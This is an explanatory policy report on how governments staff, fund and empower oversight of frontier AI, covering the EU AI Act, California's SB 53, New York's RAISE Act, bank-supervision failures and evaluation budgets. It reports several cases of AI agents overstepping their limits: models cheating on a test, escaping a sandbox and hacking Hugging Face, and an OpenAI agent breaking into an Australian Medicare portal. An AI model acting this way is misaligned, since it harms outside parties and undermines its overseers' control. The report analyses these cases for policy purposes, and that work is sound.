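# Government capacity and authority to oversee advanced AI, and how to keep that oversight democratic

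## What does overseeing advanced AI require of a government?

Government oversight of advanced AI means finding out what the most capable AI models can do, setting conditions on the companies that build them, and acting when a company breaks those conditions. The field is young. The European Union's AI Act has placed duties on the makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, California passed a law on the largest developers a month later, and the United Kingdom and the United States each run a public body that tests models. The companies that governments oversee are rich. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of research on AI sovereignty, cites $285.9 billion of private AI investment in the United States in 2025.

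A **general-purpose AI model** can do many different tasks, and other firms can build it into their own products. Claude, for example, can both answer a student's question and write a company's software. *General-purpose AI models*, by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, contrasts such models with a specialised model that only detects faulty components on a production line. The EU places extra duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", which the European Commission describes as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time.

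A **frontier developer** is a company, such as OpenAI, that trains the most capable of these models. The legal definition varies from law to law. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), listed in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It reserves the heavier duties for "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) explains that governments use computing power, which SB 53 measures in operations, as a proxy for capability and risk.

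**State capacity** is a government's practical ability to carry out its decisions. An office that receives a report of a dangerous malfunction has capacity if somebody there can judge how serious it is. **Enforcement authority** is the legal power to demand information, order changes, restrict a product or punish a breach, for instance by seeking a penalty from a developer that never published a required safety plan. **Accountability** is the duty of those who hold such power to explain their decisions to someone who can correct or remove them, as a minister does before a parliament.

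### The tasks, in order

To oversee advanced AI, a government first needs to know who is building what. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, proposes that they at least require reports on capabilities, incidents and stocks of hardware, and protect employees who blow the whistle. Without these measures, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed.

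Next, officials have to test what they hear. An evaluation, which is a structured test of what a model can do and how it behaves, can correct a general impression. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a joint evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart (then called CAISI, now CAISSI) showed that open models were still materially behind the leading companies' closed models on cyber tasks. When the downloadable model Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, it had looked as if open models had nearly caught up.

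A government also needs rules for developers to follow. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon.

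Rules are of little use unless someone notices when a company breaks them. California relies on companies to report. They must notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of a critical safety incident within 15 days, and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. By default, they must also submit a summary every three months of the risks from models they use internally. Once a government detects a problem, it has to respond. California law provides for civil penalties, but a real emergency would require much more. Finally, the government has to explain what it did. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report, with the incidents anonymised and aggregated.

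Each task depends on the one before it, so an early failure can undermine all the later ones. SB 53 forbids a developer to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but an official who cannot test the model cannot easily tell whether a statement is false, and the law excuses false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. SB 53 also counts the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. A company whose most dangerous model has been stolen may therefore have no incident to report if nobody has been hurt yet. Later failures also do damage. A regulator that finds a breach but lacks the power to act cannot correct it, and if a regulator acts without explaining itself, nobody can tell whether its order was justified or arbitrary.

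Governments are also furthest behind on the later tasks. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) compared countries on six dimensions and found the most progress in setting up institutions, while incident reporting, emergency response and cross-border warnings lagged. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a study of AI governance in North Carolina, suggests why. The state's executive could create an inventory of AI systems on its own, within an existing office. A complaint process with real authority needed new staff and legal standing, and public enforcement needed the legislature to act, where two bills with enforcement provisions were still in committee. North Carolina was not trying to supervise frontier developers, but the mechanism looks general, since making an inventory costs little and offends few people.

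### Why AI makes this hard

Companies know far more about their models than officials do. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that this gap makes it harder for governments to draft rules and to enforce them, and that few fields have fiercer competition for talent. More disclosure does not automatically close the gap. In *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) point out that officials may order a company to open up its system but lack the means to check whether it has done so.

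Models also change within months, much faster than laws do. To account for this, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's key definitions every year, which is frequent for a statute but still slow for this industry. Tests have trouble keeping up as well. *The Closing Window* notes that benchmarks often miss important capabilities.

Advanced AI is also hard to oversee because it has so many uses. A medicines regulator approves a drug for a named condition, but a general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses, since thousands of other firms build it into products that its developer may never hear about. A flaw in the model can appear in all of these products, yet an official who inspects one learns little about the rest.

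A model can cause harm before its release, because a company can use it for its own research, or lose control of it during a test, months before any customer sees it. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Yet the EU's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market.

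### When banks measured their own risk

Bank supervision before the 2008 financial crisis is a well-documented case of officials having formal authority over something they could not assess. Banks must hold capital, which is money of their own that absorbs losses, and they must hold more of it when their assets are riskier. Under the international rules known as Basel II, large banks could calculate and report this risk using mathematical models they had built themselves, once a supervisor had approved the models.

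In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) opened a scheme of this kind to Wall Street's investment banks. One of them, Bear Stearns, collapsed in March 2008. *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008), by the SEC's Office of Inspector General, found that about thirteen staff monitored the firms and seven inspected them. The SEC directly supervised five firms and approved four of them before it finished inspecting them. Bear Stearns dealt mainly in mortgage securities, but its risk managers specialized in exotic derivatives. A review of its mortgage models that should have come before the subprime crisis was still unfinished when the firm collapsed. The SEC's supervisors knew about the understaffing. They also knew that the firm's mortgage holdings had exceeded its internal limits and that its borrowing was high, with about 33 dollars of assets for every dollar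 of shareholders' equity shortly before the collapse, but they did not make it change course. By its own figures, Bear Stearns met the capital requirement throughout, including the week it collapsed.

The audit expressly did not try to establish what caused the collapse, and the SEC's staff replied that the firm's scenario planning was in line with the industry's, because the entire banking sector had missed the scale of the housing decline. The scheme was also voluntary, which the SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, saw as the main problem. When he shut it down, he said the previous six months had made it "abundantly clear that voluntary regulation does not work", according to American Banker's *SEC Ends Bank Program After Bear Stearns Report*.

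Compulsory regulation can also fail. Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) had statutory powers over the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS), but the bank failed in October 2008 and took £45.5 billion of public money. The FSA's own review, *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011), reports that six people supervised the bank in August 2007, compared with 23 by 2011. The supervisors relied on assurances from the bank's management and were mostly doing what their superiors expected of them. The review calls the capital rules "severely deficient", though regulators around the world had believed they were sophisticated. The FSA later estimated that RBS's core capital at the end of 2007 was about 2% of its risk-weighted assets, below the post-crisis minimum of 4.5%. Politicians had also wanted light regulation. In 2005 the FSA's chairman wrote to assure the prime minister, Tony Blair,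 that the FSA spent only a fraction of what American regulators spent on supervising banks of similar size.

Afterwards, the FSA's lawyers looked for someone to punish and concluded that no case had a reasonable chance of success. Poor commercial judgement was not in itself a breach, and the lawyers had to judge conduct by what was reasonable at the time, including what the FSA had known and how it had responded. Weak testing in 2006 therefore left the FSA without the means of enforcement in 2009. SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith could limit enforcement in the same way.

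The problem was not limited to these two agencies. In Germany, even careful approval of each model did not stop banks from understating risk. *The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) used data on individual German loans from a period when banks were moving to the model-based rules one portfolio at a time. Behn and colleagues' brief for the Cato Institute says supervisors withheld approval of each model until they felt comfortable with it. Approved portfolios reported lower risk than those still waiting, but had higher actual defaults and losses. The version published by the European Central Bank estimates that the models underpredicted default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points, and that the problem was worse where a bank had more to gain.

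The comparison with AI is imperfect because AI risk is harder to check in one way and easier in another. Supervisors could eventually count loan defaults and discover that the risk models were wrong, but catastrophic AI risk has no similar record of past cases. However, an outsider with access can test an AI model directly and repeatedly before anything goes wrong, which no one could do with the American housing market.

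### Too weak, or answerable to nobody

The banking story illustrates one of two dangers, a state too weak to oversee the companies it is responsible for. The other is a state that oversees them effectively but answers to nobody. Engin and colleagues call the first, legitimacy without ability, "institutional impotence" and the second, ability without legitimacy, "authoritarian efficiency."

The second danger is easier to see in the more ambitious proposals. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests making the newest AI chips available only to developers who submit to oversight, so that governments know about every frontier training run and have assurance that it is safe. This might well work, but it would also let whoever runs the scheme decide which companies may develop frontier AI, and a government could use that power to reward its friends or extract favours.

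Milder laws raise the same problem on a smaller scale. Incident reports under SB 53 are exempt from California's public records law for understandable reasons of security and trade secrecy, but the exemption also makes it hard for citizens to find out whether the officials who read the reports did anything. Naming an agency to be in charge does not settle the question because, as *Who Can Change Course?* observes, a mandate identifies the responsible institution, but only records of its decisions establish how it operates.

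One approach is to divide power among several partly independent centres that watch one another, including laboratories, governments and large investors. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) favours this approach because no single organisation controls the whole chain from chips to deployment. An agreement among the laboratories would not bind them, as the paper concedes, so somebody in the arrangement still needs enforcement authority.

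### The case for leaving it to existing law

Many people think governments should not create new institutions to oversee AI. They argue that fraud, negligence and discrimination are already illegal, whatever tool the offender uses. If a model injures someone, a court can make its developer pay, which gives the party that knows most about the risk a reason to reduce it. No official has to understand the model beforehand. Customers can also leave a supplier whose product causes problems. These critics expect a new regulator to write rules for outdated models and impose paperwork that only large companies could absorb. Worse, it might approve systems it does not understand, making everyone less careful.

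Evidence from banking supports this view. Behn and colleagues found that large German banks gained from the model-based rules at the expense of smaller ones, and their Cato Institute brief concludes that simpler, more transparent rules would do more for stability than another layer of complexity. Some members of the public raised similar doubts with the working group behind *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), saying that, given the state's regulatory capacity at the time, guardrails could turn out ineffective or "outright counterproductive". The Trump administration has preferred a light approach, although Congress failed to pass a moratorium on state AI laws, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025).

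A more moderate version would keep the existing agencies but give them more technical expertise. In *Regulatory Policy and Practice on AI's Frontier*, published in The Regulatory Review, John Nay and former SEC commissioner Troy Paredes argue that agencies should loosen requirements that predate modern AI, keep policing harmful conduct, and hire engineers and AI researchers to work alongside their lawyers. Both men work for Norm Ai, an AI company.

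Much of the disagreement comes down to who bears the loss when things go badly. In his foreword to the RBS report, the FSA's chairman explained that when an ordinary company takes a foolish risk, its investors suffer most and can sack the management, but when a bank does, the public pays and so has a reason to interfere beforehand. If AI accidents turn out to be limited in size and traceable to someone who can afford the damages, as with faulty appliances, liability and competition may be enough. They are poorly suited to the harms SB 53 addresses, where the victims may be dead and the damages may exceed what the company is worth.

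Liability and competition also depend on information. A plaintiff has to show what the model did, and a customer has to hear that it misbehaved, so even someone who wants none of the later tasks of oversight still needs the first ones. Banking offers strong evidence that legal authority fails without the competence to use it, and may reassure people while it fails. The evidence does not show whether a new regulator would do better than an old agency with new staff, but either would have to hire people who can tell when a company's account of its own model is wrong.

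## What staff, money and computing do overseers need?

Checking a developer's account of its own model takes several kinds of expert. In July 2026, two OpenAI models that were trying to cheat on a test broke out of their secure test environment, got onto the internet through an unknown flaw in another company's software, and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026).

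A government looking into this would want a model evaluator to rerun the test, find out how often the models try to escape, and check whether OpenAI's fix stops them. A security specialist would trace the route the models took and look for other ways out. A lawyer would have to work out whether the AI Act's exemption for testing before release covers the case, which is unclear according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026). Investigators would collect logs and compare them with the company's account. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that the European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many such incidents happened, where they affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards. The Commission needs staff who can tell whether the replies are complete.

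Governments need biologists to judge whether a model would give real help to someone making a biological weapon, though biologists would have little to do in the Hugging Face case. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, expects America's testing centre, CAISSI, to build tests for this with the Department of Energy or the Department of Homeland Security, which have relevant expertise.

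Procurement staff buy computing time, hire outside specialists and arrange access to models. Access can be hard to get. IFP reports that the US agency defending critical infrastructure against hackers still could not use Claude Mythos weeks after Anthropic released it. The model is much better than its predecessors at carrying out cyberattacks on its own.

### Three offices compared

The Commission announced in May 2024 that its AI Office would have more than 140 staff when it opened that June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). But in December 2024 the German MEP Axel Voss counted around 85, of whom around 30 worked on implementing the AI Act. By autumn 2025 the total was above 125, according to *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, from the news site Transformer.

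Shortly before the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026, its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the AI Office had over 140 staff, including over 40 in the AI safety unit. Most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Stan put the unit at 36 people in late July, and the New York Times, as summarised by Uuk, put it at about 40 in September. The differences may come from vacancies or from who counts as a member, but all these figures are small for a unit that has to assess the most advanced models of every company selling in the EU.

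*EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), from the Czech technology site AI Founders, predicts that a team of 36 will enforce the Act selectively, mostly in response to complaints. Eight think tanks have asked the Commission to raise the number to 160 by 2030. MLex's *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reports that the Commission wants to hire another 53 people, partly to centralise enforcement.

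Britain's AI Security Institute has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It also has priority access to public computing facilities under a national programme worth over £1.5 billion, though the institute can't spend that money itself.

CAISI has much less. Congress gave it $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The instructions accompanying the spending law, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in Commerce, Justice and Science bill*, provide "no less than" $55 million for AI research at CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), but only "up to" $10 million for CAISI, so the centre could receive less than that. CAISI also received a $10 million loan from a government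 technology fund, spread over two years, so IFP puts its resources in 2026 at about $15 million.

To estimate how many staff such sums would pay for, IFP starts with a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington. It estimates that each employee costs about $350,000, including benefits and running costs. It adds 10% for other overheads, then a further 10% of that subtotal for contracts and 8% for computing. The total is roughly $454,000 per person, so $10 million pays for 22 people and $15 million for 33.

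| Body | Money | People | Advertised or assumed technical pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | €46.5m at launch, not a yearly figure | Over 140, with 36 to about 40 in the safety unit (2026) | $55,000 to $120,000, with little tax (2025) |
| AISI (UK) | £66m a year, about $89m | About 250 (August 2025), now with over 100 technical staff | £65,000 to £145,000, about $88,000 to $196,000 |
| CAISSI (US) | $10m a year, about $15m with the loan (2026) | About 33 affordable at IFP's cost per head, not a headcount | $195,200, the top of the ordinary scale |

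These headcounts aren't directly comparable. AISI does research and doesn't enforce rules, so it can assign nearly all its staff to advanced models. The AI Office has well over 100 responsibilities, by Transformer's count, and many of its 140 staff do other work, such as promoting European AI. The relevant headcount for supervising frontier developers is closer to 40 than to 140.

IFP estimates that CAISI needs at least $26 million a year for a minimal version of its job and $84 million to do everything the Trump administration's AI Action Plan assigns to it. On the assumptions above, the larger budget would pay for about 185 people. AISI's £66 million is about 0.005% of the roughly £1.3 trillion that the British state spends in a year. The same share of some $7 trillion in US federal spending would be around $350 million, or 35 times CAISI's appropriation. IFP calculates that matching Britain's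 share would take $850 million a year, which looks too high.

No government comes close to matching the companies' resources. Transformer reports that technical staff at the leading developers can easily earn more than $1 million a year, and that a few have received packages worth hundreds of millions. One such package would fund CAISSI for a decade or more. Private investment in American AI in 2025 was over 28,000 times CAISSI's annual budget.

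### How to hire people who could earn ten times as much

The AI Security Institute (AISI) pays technical staff more than the civil service normally allows by adding an allowance to their base salary, which avoids changing the pay scale for everyone else. Its *Expression of Interest* for technical roles lists a top-level base salary of £74,605 and a "technical allowance" of £70,395, for a total of £145,000. The government also contributes 28.97% of the base salary, about £21,600, to a pension, but nothing on the allowance.

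AISI also hires from nearly any country for many of its technical roles, and its founders freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy. In its first three months, it recruited people with more than 50 years of combined experience at frontier laboratories, according to *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, a paper by the Brussels think tank CFG. AISI's American counterpart hired the researcher Paul Christiano as head of AI safety about as quickly.

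The AI Office, by contrast, had neither a head of its safety unit nor a lead scientific adviser after more than 100 days, and both posts were still empty in autumn 2025. Recruitment took several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs in the meantime. Staff must be EU citizens, and there is informal pressure to balance nationalities. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, told Transformer that there were few European AI experts and that many preferred London, Paris or the United States to Brussels. The office did attract some strong people, including Jan Brauner from Oxford and RAND and Simon Möller from Google, but at least two of its staff left for AISI in 2025.

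AISI differs from the AI Office in its pay, speed, nationality rules, location and type of work, so it is hard to say which of these matters most to recruits. Pay cannot be the only attraction, because AISI's best offer is perhaps a fifth of what a senior researcher could earn at a frontier developer. AISI also offers early access to unreleased models, freedom to publish and direct contact with the prime minister's office, which other government jobs do not. A regulator could offer some of this, but investigating companies and drafting legal decisions will probably appeal to fewer researchers.

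The United States has several ways around its pay scale. According to congress.wiki, NIST can use special authorities to pay senior scientists above the usual cap, and the proposed *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* would extend until 2035 its power to hire critical technical experts. Other agencies can lend staff to CAISI for free, and universities can second researchers to it under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. IFP calls such loans piecemeal and says they would not sustain even the minimal version of the centre.

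Michael Kratsios, the White House's science director, told Congress in July 2026 that CAISSI should attract talented people for "tours of duty", FedScoop reports. A researcher may well give up two years of industry pay but not ten. But people on short tours leave at about the time they have learned how the agency works, so permanent staff must keep the records, maintain the tests and know what a developer promised three years ago.

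Many agencies can also share one central team of evaluators, which saves them from competing for the same few people. American agencies can already buy evaluation work from CAISI, and in Europe the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, supports the Commission department that contains the AI Office. Shared teams work less well in a crisis, when every agency wants the same evaluators at once.

None of these methods helps if the leadership keeps changing. Collin Burns became director of CAISI in April 2026 and left within a week. The administration pushed him out because he had worked at Anthropic, with which it was in dispute, according to Washington Post sources cited in a Ukrainian news article, *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026). His successor, Chris Fall, resigned three months later, and no one gave a reason (*Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*, Collins,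 2026). In November the centre still had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research, according to an Associated Press story, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026).

### Officials with a past, or a future, in the industry

Most people who have trained frontier models have worked for the companies that develop them. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, led the governance team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, came from Google DeepMind. AISI wanted them for that experience, but it also creates conflicts of interest. An official may own shares in a former employer, or be lenient with a company that might later offer them a job. Even an honest official who has spent years at a company may share its view of which risks are serious.

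Governments have standard remedies for the first two problems. American law makes it a crime for federal officials to work on a matter that affects their own finances, so an official with shares in Anthropic must sell them, get a waiver or stay out of Anthropic's cases (called recusal). An ethics rule also tells officials to recuse themselves from cases involving an employer they left within the past year if a reasonable person would doubt their impartiality, unless their agency decides otherwise. Senior officials who leave government must wait through a one-year "cooling-off period" before they lobby their old agency. EU officials must report new jobs to their institution for two years after they leave.

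Recusal is difficult for a small office. If AISI permanently barred Leung from OpenAI's cases and Irving from Google DeepMind's, it would lose senior expertise on two of the handful of developers it exists to test. A ban of about a year would do less harm and should cover the period when ties to old colleagues are strongest. Long cooling-off periods can also deprive the office of expertise, because tours of duty depend on people being able to return to industry. A researcher who cannot work in AI for two years after leaving government may never join.

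Disclosure is less burdensome. An agency can publish its senior staff's former employers, financial interests and recusals, and have a second evaluator review any finding about a former employer. These steps don't address shared assumptions, for which the best remedy is probably to hire some people from universities, the security services and other regulated industries. A conflict-of-interest rule would have kept Burns away from cases involving Anthropic, his former employer, for a time. If the Post's sources were right, the administration instead removed him from the job entirely because of its quarrel with the company.

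### Why a cheap test can mislead

Evaluators often test a model's hacking ability by giving it a practice network to break into and a limit on its computing. If the model reaches the limit without succeeding, they record a failure. An attacker with more money could let the model run longer or restart it many times.

Suppose a model succeeds at a task in one attempt out of 50. An evaluator who has enough computing for only ten attempts has an 18% chance of seeing a success, because the chance of ten failures is 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 82%. With 200 attempts, the chance of seeing at least one success rises to 98%. The model is equally dangerous in both cases, but an evaluator limited to ten attempts will usually report that it cannot do the task.

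AISI warned in a July 2026 briefing that readers should always interpret an estimate of a new model's cyber risk alongside the computing budget behind it, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). Developers and officials who rely on cheap tests could misjudge whether a model is safe to release.

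Testing a model takes staff time as well as computing. How well a model performs depends on the software around it, such as the tools it can use and how it keeps notes, so evaluators have to try many set-ups to find its limits. They then read hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning to see whether it failed because the task was too hard or because the question contained a mistake, as IFP describes. An office can save money by running cheap tests on every model and expensive ones only on models that come close to a danger level. But if the cheap tests understate what models can do, some dangerous models will never get the expensive tests.

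IFP's budget may therefore be too low. It allots 8% to computing, which is less than $6 million a year even for the full $84 million version of CAISSI. IFP also assumes that evaluators can use a test for many years before it needs major changes, which seems optimistic given how quickly models outgrow their benchmarks. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that governing agents effectively takes costly investment that governments currently struggle to deliver, and the expense of testing is one reason to agree.

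### Who should pay

CAISI depends on Congress to fund it every year, a process that is slow compared with AI development. The president's request for the 2027 fiscal year included $27 million for the centre, but officials prepared it before Mythos came out. A group of House members wrote to the leaders of the appropriations committee to support full funding for NIST's AI work (*House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding*, 2026). OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give CAISI more funding, according to ABC News.

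Congress has discussed larger sums. Representative Jay Obernolte's bill to put the centre into law provides $20 million a year, though he thinks it will need closer to $100 million. FedScoop reports that he offered an amendment for that amount and then withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know the right figure. A separate discussion draft from June 2026 would authorise $100 million a year until 2029, according to Tech Jack Solutions. Authorising money only permits Congress to spend it, and a later spending law would still have to provide it.

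Many regulators charge the industry instead. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from the companies it licenses, through annual fees and hourly charges for work on particular plants. Since 1992 drug companies have paid the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review their applications, and the fees allowed it to hire many more reviewers.

A fee on AI developers could be small. If the fee were 0.1% of yearly revenue, a company with $50 billion in revenue would owe $50 million, which is five times CAISSI's annual appropriation and about nine hours of the company's sales. A company with $500 million in revenue, the threshold for California's heavier duties, would owe $500,000. At this rate, developers would need combined revenue of $84 billion to fund IFP's full version of CAISSI.

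The base for the fee matters as much as the rate. The EU already charges very large online platforms for supervision under its Digital Services Act, which now covers ChatGPT, but it caps each platform's fee at 0.05% of worldwide net income, so a platform without a profit pays nothing, however many people use it. Revenue would be a better base for AI companies, which may spend heavily on computing for years before they make a profit. A developer that keeps a dangerous model for its own use may have no revenue either, so the law would also need a minimum fee or a charge based on the computing used in training.

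Fees can protect a regulator from politicians who want to underfund it, and they spare taxpayers the cost of overseeing rich companies. But the regulator risks becoming dependent on the companies that pay. The FDA negotiates its fee programme with the drug industry every five years, including target times for decisions, so the companies also influence how fast the agency works. Dependence is worse when few companies pay. Washington Mutual, which in 2008 became the largest American bank ever to fail, had supplied 12 to 15% of its federal supervisor's revenue, according to a US Senate investigation. Frontier AI has so few large developers that one could easily provide a third of a regulator's income.

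Fees don't guarantee an adequate budget either. Britain's Financial Services Authority got its funding from fees on the firms it regulated, but it had only six people supervising the Royal Bank of Scotland.

Congress could make the regulator less dependent on individual companies by setting the fee rate in law, collecting the money into the Treasury and giving the regulator a multi-year budget that stays the same whichever companies pay. No developer could then threaten the regulator's income by moving abroad or disputing its bill. But Congress could still collect the fees without raising CAISI's budget from $10 million a year.

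## How can a regulator find out what a developer is doing?

Even a well-staffed regulator can learn only what developers publish, what their employees tell it and what the law requires developers to hand over. California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act mostly require developers to describe their own practices. The EU can also demand documents and access to the models.

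### What developers declare about themselves

A register is the weakest of these powers, because it shows only which companies are in the business and how to contact them. California has no register, but from 1 January 2027 a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement. The final law, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires the statement to list the company's trading names, addresses, main owners and three contacts. The statement need not describe any models, though the office that collects it may ask for more information. New York divides the cost of that office among the large developers, much as other regulators charge the industries they oversee.

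California and New York both require large frontier developers to publish a safety framework for catastrophic risk and, with each new frontier model, a transparency report that summarises their risk assessments and the results. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the two laws mandate identical frameworks and reports. The wording differs slightly, however. In California a developer must describe how it "approaches" each subject, while in New York it must describe "in detail" how it "handles" them.

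A framework shows what a company has promised, and the company decides how much to promise. Both laws penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework. A company that promises to release no model until two separate teams approve it therefore takes a bigger legal risk than one that promises "appropriate safeguards", so the laws may encourage vague promises.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) also lets companies black out parts of what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. SB 53 doesn't give any official a specific power to read it, though the attorney general could try to get it using general investigative powers.

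### Incident reports and the Medicare breach

Officials learn from incident reports about things that have already gone wrong. California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. New York gives a developer 72 hours after determining that one has occurred, or after learning enough to reasonably believe one has. Both states let the developer correct its report later, so it can meet New York's shorter deadline without finishing its investigation.

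The bigger limit is the definition of an incident, which is the same in both laws. Three of its four categories require actual harm: death or injury from theft of or tampering with a model's weights, death or injury from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Companies don't have to report anything else, including most near misses.

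A breach in Australia shows how much this could miss. Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. The company was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, the agent hacked into a Medicare statistics portal run by another, Services Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened next.

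OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, following a review of billions of agent runs. The team emailed Services Australia 29 days later, on 10 September. The message went to an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public, where staff noticed it after almost 36 hours. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

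The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public on 23 September. According to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026), his deputy, Richard Marles, called the delay utterly unacceptable but the impact "relatively minor", because the agent had reached aggregated statistics and no individual's medical data. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and admitted it should have responded better.

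Counting from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report the breach by 27 August if California's deadline had applied, and by 15 August if New York's had. Either deadline would have brought the report at least two weeks sooner, but neither would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI documented the breach. A deadline that starts at discovery gives a company little reason to search its logs. Legislators could instead count the deadline from when a reasonably careful developer would have noticed the breach, or require companies to monitor their agents for break-ins.

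The breach probably didn't meet either state's definition of a critical safety incident, because nobody died or was injured and the known facts do not suggest that the agent deceived OpenAI. Even a report to California might not have reached the Australian government, because SB 53 lets officials pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but does not mention foreign governments. New York's office may pass them to "other governmental entities", which is broader.

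### Employees who know more than the reports

Employees can reveal what a company has left out of its reports, such as a test result that managers ignored. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to each person who uses it and report the complaints to directors every quarter.

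These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models and sees something alarming must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations but may not help if the danger involves no violation. A company can also divide up the work to limit what its staff find out.

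SB 53's whistleblower rules cover dangers from any of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, however little computing it took to train them. In this respect, they are broader than any other part of the law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the RAISE Act has no whistleblower protection.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
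| Frontier model | Over 10^26 training operations | The same |
| Large developer | Over $500 million in revenue the year before, with affiliates | The same |
| Territory | No stated limit to models in California | Models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |
| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
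| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Every three months, or another schedule that the office accepts |
| Register | None | Public list, renewed every two years |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |

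In both California and New York, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, and only against large developers. A smaller frontier developer must also report incidents, but it faces no penalty under either clause if it fails to. New York's office can separately charge a large developer $1,000 a day for failing to file its disclosure statement. The office can also write further reporting rules, whereas California's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature.

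### How the EU gets from a suspicion to the model

The AI Act lets the European Commission investigate further when a company's own account is not enough. Under Article 90, the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, can send the office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk although nobody has classified it that way. The panel has to give its reasons and describe the facts. The Commission can then use its investigative powers, but it doesn't have to.

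The European Commission can also act without an alert. *Article 91*, in the Commission's online edition of the Act, allows it to request the technical documentation that providers must keep and any other information it needs to assess whether they comply. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. In a formal request, the Commission must state the legal basis and purpose, specify the information it wants, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The panel can't demand documents from a company, but it can ask the Commission to do so.

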